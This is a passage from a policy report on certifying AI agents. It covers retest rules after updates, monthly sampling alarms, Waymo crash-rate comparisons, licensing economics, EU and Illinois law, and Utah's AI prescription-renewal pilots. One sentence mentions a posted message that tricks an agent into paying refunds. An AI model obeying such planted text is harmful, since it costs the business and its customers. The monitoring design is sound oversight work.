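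| Testing procedures instead of reading them | Mixed studies of hospitals | No direct comparison of the two approaches |

The ranked remedies address different problems, so one can't replace another. Gujarat's reforms would make a certifier report honestly, but an honest report is still misleading if the agent has memorized the test. Fresh test cases don't help if the vendor can switch to a certifier that uses old ones.

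A scheme with little money should probably start with fresh cases and surprise retests, since it can add both without anyone's permission. Changing who chooses and pays the certifier is harder, because vendors and certifiers both have reasons to resist. The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. Those figures rest on strong assumptions, but they make it hard to dismiss independent payment as too expensive to try.

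## Keeping the certificate valid and checking whether it predicted

Random assignment and surprise retests can make a certificate accurate on the day the certifier issues it. After that, the agent and the people who use it may change. The certifier has to know when the result no longer applies, and check the agent's record in use to see whether the result was a good forecast.

### Which changes need a new test

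A vendor may add a tool, rewrite the agent's instructions, or switch to a new underlying model, sometimes because the model's developer has withdrawn the old one. Even new instructions can change how well the agent judges when to hand a case over.

Other changes happen without the vendor doing anything. For example, a shop may start selling abroad and get different customers, or somebody may find a message that tricks the agent into paying refunds and post it online.

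A certifier could sort the changes by what they might break:

| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, new task, new tool that can take actions, or higher limits | Full retest before release |
| Rewritten instructions, an update to an existing tool, or a new group of users | Partial retest: the cases the change could affect, every case for a severe harm, and a small fresh random sample |
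| A newly discovered attack | Partial retest with that attack, even though the agent is the same |
| Lower limits, or a cosmetic change to the chat window | Notice to the certifier |

The boundaries are a matter of judgment. If the vendor can't say what a change could affect, a full retest is safer.

In a partial retest, the certifier should run the old and new versions on the same cases and read the ones where their results differ. Two versions that each fail 10 of 1,000 cases have equal scores, but if the new version fails a different ten, nobody has examined those failures, and some could be worse than the old ones.

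If each update is allowed a failure rate half a percentage point higher than that of the version before it, an agent's failure rate can rise from 1% to 6% over ten updates without the agent failing a retest. Retests should therefore compare each update with the version that last passed the full test, and the certificate should expire after a year or two in any case.

For medical devices that use AI, the FDA instead lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. They can include significant changes that would otherwise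 need separate authorisation, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

The rule in the table depends on how much a change could break, while the FDA's depends on whether the manufacturer foresaw the change. Agreeing on the tests in advance is worth copying because it stops the vendor from picking whichever test the new version happens to pass. A shop that rewrites its refund policy every quarter could agree once on a pass mark and a test of 500 cases, then use fresh cases each time.

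It would work less well for a new underlying model, since a vendor can hardly describe the effects of a model that doesn't exist yet. The FDA's plan also leaves the agreed validation to the manufacturer. Given Gujarat's experience with auditors, whoever runs an agent scheme should repeat at least some of those tests.

### Monitoring the agent in use

Suppose a refund agent failed 1% of its test cases, and reviewers check a random 300 of its real cases each month. They should find about three failures. The certifier sets an alarm at eight failures, which an unchanged agent would reach in about 1% of months.

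| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 3% | 68% |
| 3.4% | 80% |
| 5% | 98% |

In a given month, this sample has an 80% chance of triggering an alarm only if the failure rate rises from 1% to at least 3.4%. If the rate doubled to 2%, the agent would run for about four months, on average, before the alarm. At 10,000 cases a month, it would fail about 400 extra times in that period.

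Reviewing 1,000 cases a month, with the alarm at 18 failures, would detect a rise to about 2.1%, but at five minutes a case it would take 83 hours a month instead of 25. Another option, which requires less reviewing, is to combine three months of the smaller sample and set a second alarm at 17 failures in 900 cases. This detects a rise to about 2.3%, but more slowly, and the count has to restart with each new version of the agent.

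No affordable sample will catch rare harms, so the certifier also needs incident reports and complaints.

American crash-reporting rules for automated cars are a reasonable model. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules for fully automated systems. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It reports less serious crashes monthly, except those in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage was minor. The reporting period starts when the company hears an allegation, even if it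 hasn't checked it. For a prescription agent, a patient's complaint about a dangerous renewal could start the reporting period in the same way.

Reports should consist mainly of fixed questions and attached logs, because a vendor's own account can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model classify crashes from the operators' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Its classifications drifted towards the operators' version of events, even though it was instructed to use only the point of contact.

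The certifier and vendor should agree on the triggers for suspension before the agent goes into use. For example:

- The agent does something that its limits should have made impossible, such as paying a $500 refund. Suspend it at once, because a block has failed.
- The vendor releases a new version without the required test. Suspend it until the test is done.
- The agent probably caused a serious injury. Suspend it while someone investigates.
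- The monthly sample sets off the alarm. Have a person approve every action while reviewers check another 1,000 cases.

The response to the monthly alarm is milder because an unchanged agent has about a one-in-eight chance of setting it off at least once in a year.

Buyers also need to know when a certificate is suspended. A public register should list each certificate's scope, version, test date, score and status. If a certificate is withdrawn, its entry should stay in the register and give the reason. Otherwise a vendor could lose a certificate and apply again under a new product name. According to Penn LDI, the database in Bressman and colleagues' licensing proposal would also include plans for correcting each disciplined model.

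### How a scheme can test its own predictions

Monitoring shows how an agent is doing now. To learn whether the test predicted that, the certifier has to keep records that a pass-or-fail scheme would normally throw away. These include every candidate's score, broken down by type of case, even for candidates that failed. They also include the number of cases each agent handled and the number that went wrong. The certifier also has to write down the outcome measure before seeing any outcomes.

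An analyst who can choose the definition of a "serious" crash after seeing the data can change the result, as towing shows. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other party's was. A tow doesn't always mean a serious crash, because operators collect an automated car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. If any tow makes a crash serious, reversing crashes appear to be 10 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. If only the other vehicle's tow counts, automated cars have no serious reversing crashes.

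The easiest way to check the forecast is to audit one agent's real cases. If the agent's test results implied a failure rate below 1.2%, but an audit of 1,000 random cases finds 30 failures (3%), the forecast was wrong. At five minutes a case, the audit takes about 83 hours. Auditing a single agent can't show whether one with a lower test score would have done worse.

To check whether certification scores predicted safe performance, the certifier has to compare them with outcomes across many agents. If the correlation is 0.4 across 20 agents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.72, so the test could be useless or excellent. With 100 agents, it runs from 0.22 to 0.55. Millions of cases don't help much, because each agent contributes only one score. A new scheme may have to pool its results with other certifiers' or wait years. Copies of the same agent, or slightly different versions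 of it, shouldn't count as separate agents.

Regression discontinuity, which compares agents just above and just below the pass mark, measures the effect of being certified rather than whether the certificate predicted safe performance. If the mark is 98%, agents that scored 98.1% and 97.9% are probably about equally good, so a jump in harm at the mark would come from the certificate itself. For instance, staff might check certified agents less carefully or give them harder work.

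The method takes little work if the records exist, but it needs many agents with scores near the pass mark, and those that narrowly failed must stay in use, which is possible under voluntary certification but not under a strict licence. The method also fails if vendors can retake the test until they barely pass. A cluster of scores just above the mark would be a warning sign, like the cluster of pollution readings just under the legal limit in Gujarat.

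The best way to deal with range restriction is to let some of the agents that failed work anyway. Suppose 200 agents apply and 50 fail. The certifier picks ten of the 50 at random and lets them handle real requests, with a person approving every action. In the analysis, each of the ten counts five times, so that together they represent all 50 failures. The reviewers should also check a sample of the passing agents' work in the same way, without knowing which agents passed.

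Of these designs, only this one can show how many good agents the test rejects. Reviewing 500 cases for each of the ten agents would take about 417 hours. The design measures only what the agents *propose*, so it would miss harm that builds up over several steps. Tired reviewers may also approve bad actions.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are the most fully measured case, but comparing them with human drivers still took a lot of work. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made that comparison for Waymo's driverless cars on behalf of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. They began with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving the Waymo or weren't actual crashes, plus two with no usable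 account, which left 736.

The researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or possibly for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

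Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors publish little or none. By their count, Cruise had 38 driverless crashes in 2023 and Waymo had 16. Cruise would have needed to drive about 22 million driverless miles that year to match Waymo's rate. Both companies held California's permits, but we can't tell from these counts which was safer without knowing Cruise's actual mileage.

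*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of the wider mistake of ranking systems with data collected for monitoring. California's older reports on how often test drivers took over from the software had the same problem, since each company chose its own routes and conditions. Counts of how often agents hand cases to staff would be just as misleading for ranking agents.

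IIHS wants companies to report mileage by month and place. NHTSA declined to require this in May 2026, saying that its reporting system is an early-warning mechanism and that mileage would add to the reporting burden. The burden argument isn't very convincing, since a company that runs robotaxis surely knows how far they drive. NHTSA can still ask for mileage in an investigation, and it plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry's own association has proposed a national data repository but that legislation is stalled in Congress.

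The fullest peer-reviewed comparison is still Waymo's own study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). The largest reduction was at junctions, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has since accepted two more Waymo studies, on time and location, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set out to build separate human benchmarks for different hours and days in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, because people crash more at night.

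Waymo has also applied its published method to 271 million miles, up to June 2026. Its result for injury crashes almost matches the IIHS result, but the two are based on very different rates.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless Waymo cars, all cities | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction, all cities | 81% | 82% |
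| Driverless Waymo cars, San Francisco | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Much of the difference comes from how each team handled unreported crashes. About a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raised the human rate to allow for this, whereas Teoh and colleagues left the human rate alone and removed the minor Waymo crashes. Without Waymo's correction, its 82% figure would fall to about 74%.

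Location probably explains most of the rest. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area. Some adjustment is fair because dense streets have more crashes, but a human rate five times higher in San Francisco shows how much the comparison depends on that adjustment.

### What the critics dispute

Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty automated car, 44% of those involving an occupied one and 66% of those involving human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Having nobody inside is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

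Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted ones. CleanTechnica would prefer a comparison with newer cars that have driver-assistance features. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles made this comparison, and the result changed little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo in that study had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

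*Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) described a report that put Waymo's national rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. The researchers have since retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The estimate was already weak because it relied on only three Waymo crashes. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to more than 4.

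Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes is also based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Even if Waymo was lucky and should have expected nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. The count of three could rise because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

Independence is harder to establish. IIHS did its own analysis, but it used Waymo's mileage. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator often has the best data and also an interest in the result. They want open methods and independent replication where possible, though they don't think that interest invalidates operators' studies. An outside auditor could check a sample of the mileage logs, just as a certifier could check an agent's case counts.

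These disputes affect the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether it exists, and they don't settle how well anyone predicted it. Waymo describes the crash data as a post-release check on its process for approving new software versions. The data are good evidence that the approved versions were safe. But they can't show whether the process separates safe versions from unsafe ones, because the rejected versions have no crash record.

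To validate a certificate for AI agents, the certifier would have to publish the failure rate it forecast for each version, the number of cases that version then handled, and the failures found in a random audit. It would also have to publish the same figures for some of the candidates it rejected. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT are a partial precedent. A buyer can ask any certifier for these figures before relying on its certificate.

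## Whether the certificate should be required by law

Buyers can ignore a voluntary certificate if its forecasts prove inaccurate, but they can't ignore a licence required by law. Before requiring one, a legislature should be fairly confident that it will prevent enough harm to justify the burden it imposes. Economists have measured the burden of licensing people in some detail, but much of it is time spent in training, which software doesn't need.

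### What licensing costs people

Licensed workers earn more, and their customers often pay more. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) used surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter American rules on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, with no visible change in quality or safety.

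Licensing also keeps people out of the licensed occupations. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared areas on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17–27%.

Licensing reduces movement between states less than people once thought. *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (Johnson and Kleiner, 2018) covers 22 occupations that every state licenses. People in these occupations moved between states 28% less often than other workers, but some, such as barbers and estate agents, have local clients and might not move anyway. Among people who moved at least 50 miles and already lived outside the state of their birth, the gap was only 5%. It was 7% for occupations with state-specific exams and 2% for those with national exams. An earlier draft had found a gap of 36% for occupations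 with state-specific exams. In the version published in 2020, licensing accounts for only a small part of the long decline in Americans' moves between states.

### Weighing the costs against the benefits

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) tried to combine the costs and benefits of licensing in one figure. They used a national survey in which workers report whether they hold a licence, and studied occupations that some states license and others don't. Electricians, for example, need a licence in Arizona but not in New Mexico. They compared each occupation in a state with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state.

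Moving from no licensing to full licensing raised hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%. It also delayed young workers' entry by about 1.1 years.

Kleiner and Soltas then used these changes to infer whether workers and customers were better off. If higher pay made up for the extra training, the occupation would attract as many workers as before, so the fall in employment implies that workers were worse off overall. If customers valued the improvement in service more than the rise in price, total spending would rise. It seems to have fallen, although the estimate is imprecise.

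The combined loss was about 12% of the occupation's surplus, the total benefit workers and customers get from trading with each other. Workers bore about 70% of the loss, because higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of training. For customers, higher perceived quality offset about 80% of the price rise, and the remaining loss could be due to chance.

The 12% estimate is uncertain, ranging from 8% to 22% depending on two values that the researchers took from earlier work. When they compared only similar occupations within a state, the fall in employment shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant. They also don't fully know why some states license an occupation and others don't.

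The result doesn't apply to doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas estimate, by extrapolating from their data, that a licence raises the value customers place on such work by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile.

Kleiner and Soltas's method also counts only benefits that customers notice and pay for. It leaves out harm to passers-by and harm that customers underestimate, such as a handyman's bad wiring. To reverse the result, each year of required training would have to make the work at least 8.6% more valuable to outsiders, compared with the roughly 6% more that customers would pay. Kleiner and Soltas think this implausible for the occupations they studied, but admit there is little evidence. A benefit that large is easier to imagine for an AI agent that can change thousands of patients' medicines.

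### What compulsion adds to a certificate

Most studies compare licensing with no regulation, but a regulator of AI agents may be choosing between a licence and a voluntary certificate. American nursing offers a more direct comparison, because every state certified nurses by 1950 and several made the credential compulsory over the following years.

Law and Marks (2013), in *From Certification To Licensure*, found that moving from voluntary certification to compulsory licensing had little or no effect on nurses' wages or numbers. Their later paper, *The Labor-Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* (2017), estimated a wage gain of 5–10% but again found no evidence of fewer nurses. Perhaps the law changed little because most nurses already held the certificate. If so, making a certificate compulsory would have few drawbacks or benefits. Neither paper shows whether patients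 benefited.

Other comparisons also suggest that certificates restrict the market less than licences do. Kleiner and Krueger's *Analyzing the extent and influence of occupational licensing on the labor market* (2013) links licensing to about 18% higher wages, and government certification to a much smaller gain. Chi, Kleiner and Qian's *Do Occupational Regulations Increase Earnings?* (2017) found a narrower gap in China, where wages were 15% higher with a licence and 13–14% higher with a certificate. Part of the certificate's effect came from the kind of people who chose to get one.

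The Mercatus Center recommends voluntary certification partly because a study of Texas opticians found no evidence that it raised their wages. But customers should be willing to pay more for a certified optician if they learn something useful from the certificate. This result could mean that certification is cheap, or that everyone ignores it.

### Which costs would recur for AI agents

Requiring certificates for AI agents would mostly avoid the largest loss that Kleiner and Soltas found, the time workers spend qualifying, because copies of a tested agent don't have to qualify. If a licensing law removed 29% of the agents on the market, copies of the rest could serve all the customers. But prices might rise with fewer competitors, and more clinics would rely on copies with the same faults.

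Testing fees are mostly fixed, so they favour large vendors. If certification costs $200,000 a year, a vendor whose agent handles ten million cases a year pays two cents a case, while one with 50,000 cases pays $4. A public fund could cover part of the fee for small vendors, or certifiers could share test cases to make testing cheaper.

If each state required its own test, a vendor would pay $10 million a year for fifty certificates at $200,000 each. The migration figures for national and state-specific exams also suggest that separate tests are a burden, though they show only a correlation. States could accept one common test and add cases only where their laws differ.

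Established businesses may also shape the standard. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that an occupation was significantly more likely to be regulated once it had a state professional association. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing* (2026) describes the usual alliance behind licensing as "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that supported limits on alcohol, one for moral reasons and the other for profit. Some people support licensing because they have seen harm, while existing workers support it because it limits competition.

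Doctors would have a financial interest in the rules for a prescription agent. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found that doctors earned less where nurse practitioners had more independence. Requiring a doctor to approve every renewal might improve safety, but it would also protect doctors' income, so supporters of the requirement should have to show how many errors doctors catch this way.

Retests delay improvements, a problem human licensing mostly avoids because a doctor who learns about a new drug interaction can use that knowledge the next day. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 prescription renewals a month and harms one patient in 10,000, and an update would halve that rate. If a retest delays the update by six weeks, the old version will harm about 15 patients during the delay, seven or eight of whom the update would have spared. But some updates make an agent worse, so retests are still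 needed. A law could let the vendor release the update immediately if a person approves every action until the retest is finished.

### A break-even calculation

Whether certification is worth its cost depends on how often people use the agent and how much harm the test prevents. For a prescription agent, suppose that:

- certification and monitoring cost $200,000 a year;
- 20% of all candidates are unsafe, but only 60 of the 780 that pass, as in the invented table at the start;
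- a safe agent causes one serious harm in 10,000 renewals, and an unsafe one causes 11;
- each harm costs $10,000.

An unsafe agent therefore does $10 more harm per renewal than a safe one. Choosing a certified agent instead of a random candidate lowers the chance of getting an unsafe one by 12.3 percentage points, which avoids $1.23 of harm per renewal. Certification breaks even at $200,000 ÷ $1.23, or about 162,500 renewals a year. If candidates that fail cost just as much to assess, the break-even point rises to about 208,000.

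The table changes one assumption at a time for the prescription agent, then gives a refund agent for comparison.

| | Harm avoided per use | Uses a year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription agent, as above | $1.23 | 162,500 |
| The test passes 80% of unsafe agents instead of 30% | $0.18 | 1.1 million |
| Each harm costs $1 million | $123 | 1,625 |
| Refund agent: an unsafe one makes one extra $60 error per 100 uses | $0.07 | 2.7 million |

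A weak test needs almost seven times as many uses to recover its cost, and a test that can't distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones never recovers it.

The calculation shows whether a certificate is worth having, but a law requiring one adds value only if some buyers would otherwise use uncertified agents. If those agents had failed the test, 64% of them would be unsafe (140 of 220), and each renewal moved from one of them to a certified agent would avoid about $5.59 of harm. If they were mostly good agents whose vendors hadn't paid for a test, the law would achieve much less. A regulator should therefore find out why agents are uncertified before banning them.

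### Who pays when the certificate is wrong

A legal requirement is one of four arrangements that a regulator could choose, and each puts the cost of mistakes on different people.

| Arrangement | Who pays if an unsafe agent passes | Who pays if a safe agent fails | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | The person harmed, unless they can also sue | The vendor, and everyone who would have benefited | Irreversible harm to people who didn't choose the agent |
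| Voluntary certificate | The buyer, and anyone else the agent harms | Mostly the vendor, which can still sell it | Reversible harm to the buyer |
| Liability with insurance | The vendor and its insurer | The vendor, through a higher premium | Harm that money can repair, even to people who didn't choose the agent |
| Disclosure of test results | The buyer, and anyone else the agent harms | The vendor loses some sales, but buyers can judge for themselves | Expert buyers who bear the harm themselves |

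Liability can give a vendor a reason to get a good certificate even if no law requires one. Under the assumptions above, expected claims would be $3.00 per renewal for a random candidate and $1.77 for a certified agent. If the vendor's insurer sets premiums equal to expected claims, the vendor saves the same $1.23 per renewal, so certification saves more than it costs above 162,500 renewals a year. The insurer also loses money if it trusts a bad certifier.

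This works only if victims get paid. If one harmed patient in ten makes a claim, the saving falls to 12 cents, and a vendor handling fewer than about 1.6 million renewals has no financial reason to get certified. Some patients will never learn that an agent caused their illness, and a small vendor may go bankrupt before it pays. Compulsory insurance would help with bankruptcy. Kleiner and Soltas note that American trucking already has insurance and bonding requirements to cover harm to others. But insurers have no claims history for a new kind of agent, and if they all refuse to cover it, the insurance requirement will keep that agent off the market.

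A voluntary certificate should be enough to protect a shop that buys a refund agent, because the shop chose the agent and can usually absorb a wrong payment. Its customers didn't choose the agent, but they can recover an underpayment if the shop is liable and has a working complaints process. Disclosing test results would suit a hospital with staff who can interpret them, but it would do little for a patient at a rural clinic without such staff.

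The argument for a legal requirement is strongest for agents such as driverless cars, which can kill pedestrians who never accepted the risk, and compensation can't undo a death. However, testing gives the least assurance about these harms, because a few thousand test cases without a failure can't rule out a rare fatal error. A law should therefore require hard limits on what the agent can do and a staged release, as well as a passing score.

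Prescription agents are a harder case. Patients can't easily judge the risk, and a dangerous renewal can cause permanent injury, though Friedman would still let a patient choose the agent. Requiring a licence seems justified for high-risk drugs, while certification and liability may be enough for drugs where an error is easy to notice and correct.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to certification by task, because it classifies many systems by their use. Before selling a "high-risk" system, the provider will have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider can do the assessment itself, without certification by a third party.

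These duties don't apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into products. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

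Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers rather than of specific tasks. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, must have an audit every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York do not require such audits.

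Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor will assess the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. A developer could pass this audit even if another company built a clinic's agent on the developer's model and that agent regularly renewed the wrong drugs. The developer also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, although the Act requires auditors to be free of financial conflicts.

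## Two working schemes examined

The kind of audit Illinois will require can't show whether an agent renews the right drugs. Utah's prescription pilots test this, one company at a time. AIUC-1, a private standard, is much broader, certifying agents for many kinds of business. How far to trust either scheme depends on how narrow its scope is, what counts as a failure, how many cases were checked and by whom, what happens when the agent changes, and what the results have been.

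### Permission first, examination afterwards

Utah reserves prescription renewals for licensed clinicians, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such rules for an individual company. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, signed the first agreement of this kind for prescriptions in October 2025. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

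In Friedman's terms the agreement works as a licence, because the state has promised not to act against Doctronic for work that would be illegal for other software. The state calls this regulatory mitigation and denies that it is an endorsement, and Doctronic may not mention the agreement in its advertising without the office's consent. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, quotes Bressman as saying that Utah has given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that".

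People normally take the exam before they get the licence, but Doctronic got permission first, and most of its examination happens on real patients. This order isn't necessarily bad, because staged release can give better evidence than a written test, and the office can end the agreement at any time. But because the permission came first, it provides very little evidence of how safe the software is.

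To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up the prescription in a shared database that, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), covers about 95% of pharmacies. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit its guidelines, the software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient pays $4.

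Legion, the other company with a renewal agreement, has a much narrower job.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190 common drugs | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs for depression |
| Not allowed | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes of treatment | The same, plus antipsychotics |
| Goes to a clinician | Conflicting information, complex cases, possible drug complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Suicidality, mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, or a request from the patient |
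| Doctors review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement with doctors required | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Legion's rules are easier to test than Doctronic's. A certifier can write 100 cases in which a patient mentions suicide and count how many reach a clinician. Doctronic's agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" but doesn't specify them, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the software had breached one.

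The two lists also overlap. Doctronic may renew sertraline, fluoxetine and several other antidepressants of the kind Legion handles. Legion's software must meet a numerical pass mark before it can renew them without a doctor's prior approval, but Doctronic's doesn't have to. The state seems to have learned from its first agreement. If so, it should amend that agreement to match the second.

### 250 patients for 190 medicines

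Press reports disagree about the size of Doctronic's first test. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions "in each drug class", while The Salt Lake Tribune reported 250 in total. The agreement supports the Tribune's figure, since it requires review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and does not mention drug classes there. Doctronic may choose to review more, but the agreement does not require it to.

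The list of medicines has at least nine classes, so 250 patients in each class would mean at least 2,250 reviews, whereas 250 patients in all would give each drug an average of 1.3 patients. A drug that accounts for one request in 500 has a 61% chance of being absent from 250 requests and an 8% chance of being absent from the full 1,250.

This matters more because the drugs carry different risks. The list includes vitamin C, but also two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban; flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can also cause them; and a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can lead to dependence. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, warned in an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Two hundred correct renewals of allergy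 pills are no evidence that the software would detect an ulcer in a patient taking blood thinners.

A better design would group the drugs by what can go wrong. The vitamins and antihistamines could share one test, and blood thinners could have their own 250 cases, some involving patients with signs of bleeding. Drugs that hardly anyone requests could stay off the list until there are enough cases.

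The second phase may be less thorough than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company plans to check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If they checked only 100 decisions and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

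### The study behind the application

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its software and the human clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study.

Urgent care is a different task because the patient arrives with a new complaint, such as a sore throat, and the clinician has to diagnose it. In a renewal, the diagnosis already exists, and the danger is that something has changed since, such as the patient starting a new drug, becoming pregnant or developing kidney failure. Software could diagnose sore throats well and still fail to notice that a patient has stopped having blood tests.

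The 99.2% figure is also generous. In at least 18% of the visits, the plans aligned even though the leading diagnoses differed. Some of these differences are harmless, since many minor infections get the same advice, but the overlap suggests that plans didn't have to be very similar to count as aligned.

The figure seems to have been applied to more than the study measured. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the state's commerce department cited Doctronic data in which the AI's *prescription* recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The pilot was only launching and had no results yet, so the number probably came from the urgent-care visits.

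### What happened when doctors checked

The pilot allows a rough test of that forecast. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

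The study found disagreement over treatment in 0.8% of cases, and the pilot found it in 9%, about 11 times as often. The two measures aren't identical, since asking for a blood test is milder than rejecting a renewal, but the 99% would still have been a very poor prediction for renewals.

Doctronic prefers to quote 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, when the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and the case counted as agreement if either doctor approved. This can only raise the score, because nobody describes sending approved cases for a second opinion too. If the software renewed everything and each doctor tossed a coin to decide, it would score 75%.

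The second review is based on a fair point, that doctors disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If that holds up on a random sample that includes cases where the first doctor said yes, it's a good result, perhaps as good as any software could get on this kind of measure.

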